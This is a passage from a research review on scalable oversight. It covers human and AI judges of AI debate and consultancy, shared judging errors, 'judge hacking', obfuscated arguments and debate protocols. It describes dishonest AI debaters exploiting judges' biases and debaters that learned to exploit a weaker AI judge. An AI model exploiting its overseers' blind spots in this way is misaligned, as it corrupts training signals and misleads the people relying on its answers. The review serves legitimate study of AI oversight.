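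Schoenherr and Thomson's students would have gained little from choosing what to check in this way, because their average confidence barely differed between the kinds of explanation they judged well and those they judged badly. They needed to know which kinds they judged badly more than they needed a general reminder to be humble. Jurors who settle for one story may need the same, since they also tend to be very certain. Testing whether a warning helps would require verdicts scored for accuracy, such as those researchers collect when non-experts judge AI debates.

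### Stated wishes and actual consultation

When readers in these experiments say they want an expert, they are usually saying what they would do for an imaginary friend. They do not have to find a specialist, wait for an appointment or pay. Their answers may therefore exaggerate how often people seek advice. The answers may also understate it, because someone who feels sure about a treatment still has to see a doctor to get a prescription.

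The weather study came closest to observing what people do. Participants in the two groups were about equally likely to accept an offer of more reading about artificial intelligence, and those who accepted received three further texts. But the texts were free and took no effort to find, and wanting to read more about a subject is different from wanting someone else's judgment. Salzmann and colleagues suggest a similar measure, which is to offer viewers a link to the full study and record who uses it, instead of asking whether they would like to read it.

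Following an expert's advice is also different from seeking it. *Inducing feelings of ignorance makes people more receptive to expert economist opinion* (2020) found that making people feel ignorant left them more open to what economists think. This openness helps when the opinion is already in front of them, but the finding does not show that they would have sought an economist's opinion themselves.

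An experiment that presents true and false claims in both easy and difficult texts could also measure how often participants consult an expert. After participants judge each claim, the researchers could offer them an expert's answer for a small part of their payment. This would show whether easy wording makes people less likely to ask, and whether those who ask are the ones who would otherwise be wrong.

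## Experiments with non-experts judging AI debates

Psychologists who study persuasive texts have rarely checked whether readers reach the right verdict, but AI safety researchers do so routinely because developers use human verdicts to train AI systems. In a common training method, people rate a system's answers, and developers adjust the system to give more answers like the ones rated highly. Raters who can't recognise a false answer may reward it.

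### Scalable oversight, debate and consultancy

Scalable oversight means methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that their human supervisors cannot fully check. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes the problem as how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger system. The overseer is like a non-expert judging an expert, except that the expert is a machine whose honesty is also in doubt.

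In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a method called debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge, either a person or a weaker AI system, picks one. A judge might not notice that an argument leaves out an important fact, but the opposing debater has a reason to mention it. They assumed that refuting a lie is easier than lying convincingly.

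Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an assigned answer and the judge may question it. The assigned answer is correct half the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant scores 50%. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that someone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in much the same position as a judge in consultancy. But ordinary chatbots aren't told to defend a false answer half the time, so *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares debate with a form of consultancy that doesn't force the consultant to argue for something false.

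In all these experiments, the researchers know which answer is correct. The judge usually chooses between two answers, so guessing would be right 50% of the time, and a debate that helps should make judges right more often. An argument that changes many judges' minds counts as a success only if more of them move towards the correct answer than away from it.

### Early experiments with reading questions

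The first human experiments used arguments written by people. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 writers to read long passages, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. For each question, the writers argued for a right or a wrong answer in at most 500 characters and picked one to three short snippets from the passage as support. They earned a bonus whenever a judge chose the answer they had argued for.

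The judges were 194 online workers who had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers. All could look at the whole passage. Some also saw the snippets for both answers, and others saw the snippets and the arguments. Judges did worst with the passage alone and best with the snippets but no arguments. Those who said they had read the snippets were more accurate than those who said they hadn't, but reading the arguments made no significant difference. A quarter of the judges surveyed afterwards said they mistrusted the arguments.

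The typical judge finished in about a minute, within the short 90-second limit, and changing the limit to 60 or 120 seconds in a pilot study made almost no difference. Parrish and colleagues thought the arguments might have failed because neither writer could reply to the other. Their follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added a round of counter-arguments, but judges still did about as well without any arguments as with them.

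Debate did better when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. In a 2023 experiment with this arrangement, Julian Michael and colleagues found that judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reports that many of the errors in consultancies with human judges arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, an opponent who has read the same text can show the judge that evidence.

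Akbir Khan and colleagues obtained similar results with AI debaters in 2024, with non-expert human judges reaching up to 88% accuracy. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that they also found judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, which made the judges less accurate. Since a consultant is wrong half the time, a more persuasive one misleads judges more often.

The hidden text gives an honest debater a large advantage, because a single quotation may settle the question. Many technical disputes have no such quotation, or have one that only a specialist could understand. Experiments without a hidden text have had less consistent results. In a 2024 study with AI judges, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that debate did not reliably beat letting the judge answer directly.

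### Debates about unfamiliar technology

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested human judges in debates that did not rely on a hidden text. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, including nuclear fusion, exascale computers and mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules). For each topic they wrote one true and one false general statement, such as "humans have developed supersonic aircraft" and "humans have not developed supersonic aircraft".

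They also wrote ten narrower questions on each topic, each with a true and a false answer. One was about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true answer was that the United States banned them, which limited an existing market. The false answer was that the government paid for exploratory research, then decided such flights were not viable. Someone who believes that supersonic aircraft never existed will tend to pick the false answer.

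Participants first chose between the two general statements. About half held the correct belief and half the mistaken one. Where the split was too uneven, the researchers randomly removed some responses from the larger group. This balance let them see whether debate corrected people who had been mistaken and whether it misled those who had been right.

Next, participants answered one of the narrower questions and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5, each of which had three turns of at most 100 words. Finally, participants answered the question and rated their confidence again. In the consultancy experiment, one copy defended one answer over three turns, and participants could ask it questions. In another experiment, participants read a debate but then answered a different question on the same topic.

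| | People | Right before | Right after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 20.7% | 4.3% |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.25% | 48.75% | 20.0% | 22.5% |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | – | – |

(The two other experiments added a group discussion. Carro and colleagues count 507 human judgments in all five, although the groups in their results add up to 493.)

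The improvement after debate was statistically significant (p = .028 after correction for multiple tests), while accuracy did not rise after consultancy. Participants changed their answers more often after consultancy, but they abandoned right and wrong answers at about the same rate. After consultancy, 41% of those who began with the wrong answer switched, as did 44% of those who began with the right one. After debate, 35% of those who began with the wrong answer switched, but only 11% of those who began with the right one did. Participants therefore seem to have learned something from the debates about which answer was true.

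Even so, 57.6% is not far above chance. If all 92 participants had flipped a coin, they would have done at least that well about 9% of the time. The participants began below chance, probably because the false answers were plausible, so about half of the 16-point improvement only brought them up to chance. Participants with the mistaken general belief improved from 20.0% to 44.4%, so most of them were still wrong. Those with the correct belief improved from 61.7% to 70.2%. Neither change was significant by itself after correction.

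The advantage of debate over consultancy is also less certain than the separate results suggest. Carro and colleagues report no direct test between the two for human judges. A rough calculation from the published counts suggests that debate's 8.9-point advantage in final accuracy would arise by chance about 25% of the time, and its 18.8-point advantage in improvement about 3% of the time. The advantage in improvement is larger partly because the debate group happened to start with lower accuracy.

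Besides the presence of an opponent, the debate and consultancy experiments differed in length and format. Debate participants could read up to 600 words of argument, twice as many as the consultant could write, but they only read, while consultancy participants had a conversation. Either difference could have affected how much participants learned or how sure they felt.

Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit of debate transfers to related questions. For example, after reading about the ban on supersonic flights, a participant might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. The share of right answers was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after it, but the test against chance gave p = 1.0 after correction. (Without correction, coin-flippers would do at least that well about 7% of the time.)

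They argue that the debate's effect transfers to related questions because accuracy was almost the same whether participants answered the debated question or a related one. But the margin of error on that comparison runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better, so the debate could have had its full effect on related questions or none at all.

The scoring also depends on the researchers' own statements, which no specialists checked. For example, one of the "true" general statements is that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs. Whether that is true depends a lot on what counts as an organ, so a well-informed participant could reasonably have chosen the other statement.

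### What confidence predicted

Participants' average confidence rose more after consultancy (from 57.4 to 73.4) than after debate (from 58.2 to 67.9), even though consultancy didn't improve accuracy. The scale ran from "not at all confident" to "extremely confident", so a rating of 70 does not necessarily mean a 70% chance of being right.

Across Carro and colleagues' debate and discussion experiments, participants were more often right when they were more confident. Overall, 61.3% of verdicts were right, compared with 74.0% of those given with a confidence of at least 75 and 75.0% of those with a confidence of at least 85. Confidence was therefore a better guide to accuracy here than among Schoenherr and Thomson's students, whose confidence hardly varied.

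However, only 27.6% of verdicts met the stricter threshold, so a developer who accepted only those would have to settle nearly three-quarters of the questions in some other way. A quarter of the accepted verdicts would still be wrong. Participants who had been less confident before the debate gained 3.8 to 4.6 points more accuracy than the others, but this difference was not significant.

### Voting and discussion

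To test whether several judges do better than one, Carro and colleagues grouped existing judgments into 72 panels of three people who had read the same debate. The members never met or saw each other's answers. The researchers combined their answers by majority vote and by a weighted vote that gave more confident members more influence. They also ran experiments in which people read a debate and then discussed it, either with other participants or with two AI models.

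| | Right before the debate | Right after the debate | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, 72 panels | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Weighted vote, 72 panels | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |
| Discussion among people, 127 participants | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Discussion with two AI models, 105 participants | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

Both kinds of vote improved significantly (p = .028), and 65.3% is the highest accuracy in any of the human experiments. After the debate, the weighted vote was right in only two more panels than the majority vote, so the weights added little to the benefit of voting.

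Voting also makes an improvement look bigger. If each of three judges is right with probability *p*, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

3*p*² − 2*p*³.

A majority vote moves accuracy further from 50% in whichever direction it already leans. If individual judges are right 46% of the time before a debate and 59% afterwards, for example, panels would be right 44% of the time before and 63% afterwards. The people in these panels improved by about 13 points individually, and majority voting would turn that into roughly the 19-point gain the panels showed, without any further wisdom in the group.

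The average also doesn't show how much the panels differed. When most members held the correct general belief, the weighted vote improved from 72.2% to 86.1%. When most held the mistaken belief, it improved from 19.4% to 44.4%, so those panels were still wrong more than half the time. The formula does not apply to judges who tend to make the same mistake, and theorists have studied what a dishonest debater could do with such judges.

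Discussion did not measurably improve accuracy. Groups of two to four people talked for three to ten minutes in an online chat room, where a neutral coordinator encouraged everyone to take part. Seven participants switched from the right answer to the wrong one, and six switched the other way. Average confidence rose from 56.3 to 65.8 after the debate, and to 71.1 after the discussion. The jurors in Flaton's study also gained little from discussion but became more confident.

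A person who is right but outnumbered might give in to the others. Carro and colleagues studied this with panels of AI judges, each consisting of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 instructed to hold either the correct or the mistaken general belief. When the copy in the minority held the correct belief, it gave up the right answer during discussion in 25.8% of cases. When it held the mistaken belief, it adopted the right answer in 17.7% of cases. In panels of seven copies, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%.

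The researchers suggest that incorrect positions may be more persuasive when the judges are all alike. Their statistics don't establish this, because correct minorities were not significantly more likely to switch than mistaken ones after correction for multiple tests. There was much stronger evidence that minority judges, whether right or wrong, changed their answers more often than majority judges (25.1% compared with 8.2%). In panels of seven that mixed different AI models and personas, the pattern reversed, and mistaken minorities adopted the right answer more often (27.8%) than correct ones abandoned it (11.1%). These results don't show how a *person* who is alone in being right would behave, since copies of one model may change their answers for reasons unrelated to human conformity.

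### Debates about COVID-19 claims

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) asked human judges to decide whether claims about COVID-19 were true or false. Many people already have strong opinions on this topic. The 121 claims came from a collection that experts had checked against scientific papers. One false claim was that hydroxychloroquine consistently improves the prognosis of hospital patients with COVID-19.

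The researchers surveyed 650 Americans and selected 68 as judges. Half held mainstream views, and half were sceptical, meaning they believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work. Each judge gave a verdict and a confidence rating, took part in three rounds of debate or consultancy, and then answered again. The judges could question the AI system, OpenAI's GPT-4o, in every round. It could cite a set of sources, some accurate and some containing misinformation, but the judges could not read the original papers.

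| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after | Final lead for debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 points |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |

Rahman and colleagues emphasise debate's leads over consultancy of 15.2 and 4.7 points, shown in the last column. Debate improved both groups' accuracy by about 7 points from where they started. Its lead over consultancy was larger for mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate. For sceptical judges, the lead was not significant (p = .2). The two groups also did not differ significantly in how much debate helped relative to consultancy (p = .13), so the result doesn't show that debate suits people with mainstream views better.

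The consultancy results show how much depended on the consultant being right.

| | Judge right at first | Judge wrong at first |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant argued for the truth | 90% right afterwards | 75% right afterwards |
| Consultant argued for a falsehood | 49% right afterwards | 19% right afterwards |

A truthful consultant corrected three-quarters of the judges who began wrong, and a false one misled about half of those who began right. Altogether, judges were right 84% of the time with a truthful consultant and 37% of the time with a false one. If the consultant told the truth in a share *q* of cases, judges like these would be right in about

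0.37 + 0.47*q*

of them. With *q* at 0.5, as in the experiment, this gives 60%. At 0.7 it gives 70%, the same as debate, and at 0.9 it gives 79%. So debate helps most when the adviser is often wrong, and people might do better with a single adviser if it is usually right. This is only a rough guide, because people who knew their adviser's record would presumably trust it to a different degree. But an average from consultants that lie half the time says little about advisers that seldom do.

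The judges in the two conditions weren't fully comparable either. All 68 did the consultancy sessions first, and Rahman and colleagues kept 51 of them for the debates, partly because those judges had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges therefore had more practice and were better than average. Before the debates, they were only slightly more accurate than judges had been before consultancy (63.2% against 61.4%), so they weren't much better informed, but thoughtful people may learn more from an argument. Each also judged about nine of the 448 debates, which makes the results weaker evidence than if every debate had had a different judge.

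Rahman and colleagues measured calibration with the Brier score, which is the average of

(confidence − outcome)²,

where confidence is written as a number from 0 to 1, and the outcome is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and someone who always reports 50% confidence scores 0.25. Debate improved the score from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335. After consultancy, then, judges would have done better to call every verdict a coin toss. After debate they did slightly better than that, but a judge with average accuracy who simply reported 70% every time would have scored 0.21. Judges were overconfident after both procedures, especially when their confidence was above 80%.

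### Comparing the two experiments

Debate improved accuracy in both experiments, and in both consultancy did not, although the designs were quite different.

| | Carro and colleagues | Rahman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Little-known technology | Claims about COVID-19 |
| Debaters | Claude Opus 4.5, without supplied sources | GPT-4o, with sources to cite |
| What judges did during a debate | Read it | Read it and asked questions |
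| Debates per judge | One | About nine |
| Judges in debate and consultancy | Different people | 51 of the same 68 people |
| Accuracy before debate, by general belief | 62% and 20% | 64% and 62% |

Carro and colleagues made the cleaner comparison between people, because nobody took part in both conditions and earlier debates couldn't affect later ones. Rahman and colleagues collected more judgments and used questions with better-checked answers. Their judges were also more accurate by the end (70.1% against 57.6%), perhaps because they could ask questions or because the debaters cited sources. But those judges started 22 points higher and answered different questions, so the experiments don't show which features of a debate helped.

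The last row of the table matters for interpreting each experiment's results on prior beliefs. Carro's participants with the mistaken general belief started out with far fewer right answers than the others. Rahman's sceptical judges started out almost as accurate as the mainstream ones, possibly because many of the claims had little to do with the questions that divided them. For example, one claim was that men often have higher levels of antibodies than women after exposure to the virus, and believing that the virus was man-made has little bearing on whether that is true. Carro's experiment is therefore a better test of whether debate can overcome a mistaken belief, even though Rahman's topic is more controversial. Most of Carro's mistaken participants stayed wrong.

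Neither experiment shows how well people would judge the strongest debaters. Khan's result suggests that a better model makes a more misleading consultant, so consultancy may have looked safer with GPT-4o than it would with a more capable model. A more capable debater may also be better at defending a falsehood, but its opponent will be better at exposing that falsehood.

### Explanation, data and ease of reading

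Neither Carro's nor Rahman's group varied whether the debaters offered a causal explanation or data, or how easy their arguments were to read. The accounts of Michael's and Khan's experiments describe differences in the format of the exchange and the strength of the debaters, but not in the kind of support the debaters gave. The experiments therefore measure the judges' accuracy but don't show what persuaded them.

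Parrish and colleagues came closest to testing how laypeople weigh explanations against data. Some judges saw only snippets of evidence from the passage, and others also saw arguments interpreting that evidence. Adding the arguments did not help. But no judge saw the arguments without the snippets, so the experiment can't show how well people would have judged from the arguments alone. The arguments were also mostly about what a character in a story was like or had done, rather than how a cause produces an effect.

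Rahman and colleagues had two AI models classify the persuasion strategies in each session. Both models identified conflicting evidence as a strategy in about 67% of the debates and alternative explanations in 23% to 27%. But the debaters chose these strategies themselves and may have chosen differently for different claims. If judges had done better in debates with more evidence, that might have been because more evidence exists for some claims than for others.

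Many of Carro's questions could hardly have tested how judges weigh causal explanations against data. For example, whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights is a matter of record, and an explanation of how a ban might have come about would be poor support for either answer. Debates also differ from the comparisons that helped Brem and Rips's students, who saw strong and weak arguments for the *same* opinion side by side. A debate judge sees arguments for opposite answers, and if both debaters give plausible causal explanations, the judge may still have no data to compare them with.

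## Theoretical work on judges who err in the same direction

Carro and colleagues found that panels of three still tended to choose the wrong answer when most of their members held the mistaken belief. Adding judges corrects only mistakes that differ from one person to the next.

### Random and shared errors

The following numbers are invented. On four-fifths of the questions, judges are right 80% of the time. On the remaining fifth, most people find the false answer more convincing, so judges are right only 20% of the time. A single judge is therefore right on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of all questions. For comparison, the last column gives results for judges who are also right 68% of the time but find every question equally hard.

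| Judges on the panel | Ordinary questions | Misleading questions | All questions | All questions, if equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 68% | 68% |
| 3 | 90% | 10% | 74% | 76% |
| 5 | 94% | 6% | 77% | 81% |
| 9 | 98% | 2% | 79% | 87% |
| 101 | 100% | 0% | 80% | 100% |

Larger panels approach 80% accuracy but never pass it, because they settle on the wrong answer to the misleading questions. Panels of three do about equally well in the last two columns, so an experiment with small panels can't easily show whether judges share errors. Counting votes doesn't reveal which questions are misleading, since about 80% of judges agree on an answer whether or not the question is misleading.

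The last column follows Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. In that theorem, a majority becomes almost certain to be right as a panel grows, provided each member is right more than half the time. *More, better or different?* (2024) calls the theorem's conditions "quite strict", because jurors must judge independently and all have the same fixed chance of being right. The judges in the example don't meet the second condition, because their chance of being right depends on the question.

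Shared errors do more harm in debate than in an ordinary vote because developers would use the verdicts to train the debaters. On ordinary questions, a debater who argues for the truth wins 80% of the time, so training favours honesty even though some verdicts are wrong. On misleading questions, the debater who argues for the falsehood wins 80% of the time, and collecting more verdicts only makes training reward falsehood more reliably. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues that trained debaters against a weaker AI judge. Accuracy on mathematics problems rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

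Debaters also choose their arguments, so the share of misleading questions may not stay at one-fifth. If training raised it to 60%, a single judge would be right 44% of the time and a very large panel only 40%.

AI safety researchers call the exploitation of judges' biases "judge hacking". Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) analysed it theoretically in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols*. Carro and colleagues summarise the paper as arguing that judges' systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win, and that diverse juries may reduce this risk. How much diversity helps depends on which judges' errors overlap.

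In the example, suppose that half of a very large panel comes from a second group, who are misled by a different fifth of the questions. On the two-fifths of the questions that mislead one group or the other, half of the panel is right 80% of the time and the other half 20%, so the majority is right only half the time. The panel is still right only 80% of the time overall. With three equal groups, each misled by a different fifth, members are right 60% of the time on average even on questions that mislead one group, so a very large panel would get almost everything right. Diversity therefore helps only if the people who share an error are a small enough minority.

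AI judges often share their errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), an audit of AI models that grade other models' answers, found that copies of one small model made almost the same mistakes, with error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 on one test. It also reports that juries drawn from different model families did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that its panels were worth only 2.0 to 2.4 independent votes. A correlation of 0.4 between any two judges would be enough to produce this, since the usual formula then values nine votes at 9/(1 + 8 × 0.4), or about 2.1. The errors can also lean in one direction. In *SLMJury* (2026), 60% to 65% of the three best judges' errors came from accepting a wrong answer.

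These AI judges mostly graded answers, not debates. But Carro and colleagues tested groups of AI judges on debates, and neither voting nor discussion significantly improved their accuracy, even in larger groups. Human panels may make more varied errors, though people who grew up attending the same schools and reading the same newspapers presumably share some too.

### Whether presentation sways human judges together

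Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether how a debater presents a case can push human judges in a predictable direction. The debates were about four detective stories with known culprits, with one AI debater accusing the culprit and the other accusing an innocent suspect. In 64 of the 68 debates, the researchers changed how one side presented its case without changing the evidence in the story. Each of 369 people judged one debate.

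The changes moved verdicts towards the altered side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was right or wrong. Switching which side was altered would therefore shift the vote by about 17 points. The estimate for each of the four kinds of change favoured the altered side, but none was significant by itself. Liu and colleagues kept only altered debates that had swayed at least one of six AI models, so the average doesn't show how much presentation matters in an ordinary debate.

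They also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The truthful side always spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so the gap could reflect a large shared bias toward the first speaker, or the second pair of stories may have been harder.

Judges who could tell which side had been altered were less likely to have chosen it (48%, compared with 63% of the others). Noticing the alteration may have led them to reject that side. But they identified the altered side after giving their verdict, and someone who has just rejected a side may be more willing to call it biased.

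The debaters in this experiment followed instructions about style and hadn't learned from thousands of verdicts what persuades people. In most of the psychological experiments, researchers wrote the texts to allow a controlled comparison, not to be as persuasive as possible. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Results from researcher-written texts may therefore understate how far an AI system could sway a non-expert. However, Hackenburg and colleagues measured persuasion, not accuracy, and in a debate the honest side has the same skill.

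### Narrowing a dispute to a step that a person can judge

Debate theorists hope to avoid asking people to judge a whole argument. The UK AI Security Institute describes scalable oversight as reducing hard problems to easier ones that people can judge reliably. In the simplest version of debate, one debater breaks a claim into smaller claims that together would establish it. The other picks one that is false, and the first must then break that one down. After several rounds, the dispute is about a single small step, and the judge decides only that step.

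The method requires an opponent who can find the false step. In 2020, Beth Barnes described the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater produces a long argument whose flaw nobody can locate in a reasonable time. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to say where the argument fails. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* states the underlying assumption that every bad argument has an explanation of why it is bad. Even if such an explanation always exists, the honest debater has to find it and the judge has to accept it.

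*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposed rules that deal with this problem when a claim can be broken down so that small errors in the parts don't overturn the whole. Those rules protect honest debaters only on average over many questions. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives rules that protect them on each question, for the same kinds of problem.

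In their example, an AI system called Alice has written a social science paper and claims that one of its statistical assumptions is justified. Everyone agrees that it is justified if a majority of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Alice says that two-thirds do. If there is no such majority, she must be wrong about at least one-sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those she counted as support. Even without knowing which papers these are, a second system, Bob, has at least a 25% chance of finding one by picking at random from those she counted. Ten such picks would expose her about 94% of the time, since 1 − 0.75¹⁰ = 0.94.

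If Alice instead says that 50 of 99 papers support her, one mistake would overturn the majority, and Bob would have to check all 50. The new rules let Bob object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses. A chain of reasoning in which every step must hold is even more fragile. If one of 100 steps is false, checking a step at random has only a 1% chance of finding it. Long causal explanations have this form, while a claim supported by many separate studies can still hold if a few of them are wrong. An explanation with only three steps is much less fragile and would usually survive Bob's objection.

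When the argument has several levels, the chance of ending at a false step is at least

1/*ρ*ᵈ,

where *d* is the number of levels and *ρ* measures how sensitive each level is to errors (4 when two-thirds of the papers support the claim). With three levels of 99 smaller claims each, the full argument would contain about 970,000 final questions. One debate reaches only one of them and exposes a false claim at least one time in 64. About 190 debates would therefore expose it 95% of the time. Li and colleagues also prove that no set of rules can do substantially better if all it can do with human judgment is ask questions and receive answers.

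### When people misjudge the last step

These calculations assume that the human verdict on the final step is correct. Suppose instead that people make random mistakes on 1% of final steps, and that Alice loses overall if she loses any of the 190 debates. Even if she is honest, she would win all of them only about 15% of the time. Adding a few judges would nearly eliminate the effect of these random errors. If three people voted on each step, her chance would rise to about 94%, and with five it would reach 99.8%.

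Voting would not correct a false belief that most people hold about a step. In the theory, people's answer about the final step counts as the truth, so an honest Alice who contradicts a popular misconception loses by definition. Irving, Christiano and Amodei had already raised this worry in *AI safety via debate* (2018), asking whether any argument could convince a judge when the opponent opens with a falsehood that the judge believes. Both debaters might also accept a premise that the judge rejects.

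Irving later explained the difficulty by treating debate as a shortcut for an enormous evaluation that people could in principle carry out in full. If people are systematically biased, the full evaluation may give the wrong answer, and then a reliable shortcut doesn't help. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) discusses rules that would tolerate some such errors, but offers them only as a partial remedy. Wei Dai asked in a comment how to decide how much error the rules should allow. Nobody can derive that number from the theory or from ratings of agreement and confidence. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which outlines how debate could make AI systems safe, lists good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments as separate requirements.

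### Relying on a dialogue without seeing inside the system

People who use a chatbot usually have no second system to argue against it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* studies when someone could still rely on what one system tells them, without knowing how it produced its answer. The person asks for particular details of the system's explanation and checks them, rather than judging the explanation as a whole. They reject the claim if any check fails and accept it only after enough checks have passed.

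This works if four conditions hold. The claim must stay the same throughout, and the person must decide in advance how many checks are enough. Each check must have a known chance of exposing a false claim, however cleverly the system replies. The person must also carry out the checks correctly often enough. Questions that only help the person understand don't count as evidence.

The paper's example is a conference schedule that an AI system claims has no clashes. The organiser can pick one requirement at random, such as a speaker's hours, and compare it with the records. If any bad schedule violated at least a quarter of the requirements, 11 random checks would miss a bad one 4% of the time. But if a bad schedule might violate just one of 20 requirements, the organiser would need 59 random checks to do about as well, so it would be better to check all 20.

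More checks also give a true claim more chances to be wrongly rejected. If the organiser carries out each check correctly 98% of the time, and any slip makes a good schedule look bad, a good schedule would pass all 11 checks only 80% of the time. Smaller checks can still be worthwhile, because a tired or inexperienced person may handle several easy comparisons better than one long proof.

The paper's own simulations involved no people, and the earlier evidence it cites is discouraging. In a 2020 experiment by Saunders and colleagues, each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. The conditions also fit a schedule much better than most claims a layperson reads about. Someone told that a chemical causes cancer has no list of requirements to sample and doesn't know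 how often a question about the mechanism would fail to expose a false claim.

### Four inferences for the design of judging

The psychological studies suggest several ways to help judges, but most remain untested in debates.

| Suggestion | Human debate judges | AI debate judges |
|---|---|---|
| Show rival arguments together | Tested, mixed results | Tested, mixed results |
| Require data as well as a causal story | Apparently untested, one related correlation | Apparently untested |
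| Measure ease of reading separately from strength | Apparently untested, related experiment on presentation | Apparently untested |
| Let judges defer to an expert | Apparently untested | Related method tested |

**Showing rival arguments together.** Students in Brem and Rips's study rated stories lower when they could compare them with data. Debate improved accuracy in the two most recent human experiments, while consultancy did not. But the arguments in Parrish's experiments didn't help judges, and presentation swayed Liu's judges even after an opponent had replied.

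The quality of the second argument probably matters more than its presence. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* used only AI judges and had one system propose an answer, which a critic could agree with or object to. Debate beat consultancy in three of five pairings of debater and judge, by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives right and wrong answers equal weight. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objection as testimony instead of checking it. Adding rebuttals to a single critique brought no measurable improvement. Five pairings are too few to tell whether the critic's advantage, the judge's checking or the models' general ability explains the difference.

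**Requiring data as well as a causal story.** Among Liu's participants who explained their verdict, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who focused on other things, such as motive or opportunity. This resembles Kuhn's distinction, since a motive explains why someone would commit a crime without showing that they did. But participants chose what to mention, and careful readers may be more likely both to notice physical evidence and to solve the mysteries. Some of the four stories may also have had clearer physical evidence than others.

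Liu's debaters had to keep to the facts of the story. A debater on a medical question could cite a poor study, and O'Brien's experiments suggest that references to scientists can make a false claim more believable. If a rule required debaters to cite data, someone would therefore have to check the sources. The rule would also put a true answer at a disadvantage if nobody had yet collected data to support it.

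Developers could ask readers other than the judges to rate how easy each side's text is to read, separately from how strong its argument is, then see whether judges make more mistakes when the false side is easier to read. The easiness effect is a good reason to try this, but Fick's large experiment found no overconfidence from ordinary reductions in jargon.

Liu and colleagues came closest to testing this when they gave one side more technical-sounding language. Verdicts moved towards that side by an estimated 7.2 points, but the interval ran from −3.9 to 17.8, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain. They also didn't measure how easy the arguments were to understand. Knowing that ease misleads judges would not by itself correct them, since the video about the easiness effect made no detectable difference, but developers could use that knowledge to decide which debates to review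 again.

Judges would often be sensible to defer to an expert, but scalable oversight is meant for questions on which reliable experts are scarce or don't exist, and the system being examined may know more than anyone else involved. *Confirmation bias* warns that people are more likely to defer inappropriately when they believe a system knows more than they do.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to deference with AI judges. Two stronger models that disagreed about an expert-level question looked for the premise that caused their disagreement, and either could change its answer. If they came to agree, the judge would normally accept their answer. The judges were right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after standard debate. But Jiang and colleagues assume that the models reason honestly, and if both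 models agree on a wrong answer, the judge will usually accept it. The result therefore supports deference only to experts known to be honest.

Judges could instead send a limited number of debates to an independent human specialist. They would probably choose the ones they felt least sure about. This works for random errors but may miss shared ones, because people can be confident in a common misconception. Sending a random sample as well would help. If a fifth of the questions were misleading, as in the invented example, a random sample of 50 debates would include about ten of them, and the specialist's answers would reveal a pattern of shared errors that a vote among the judges could not.
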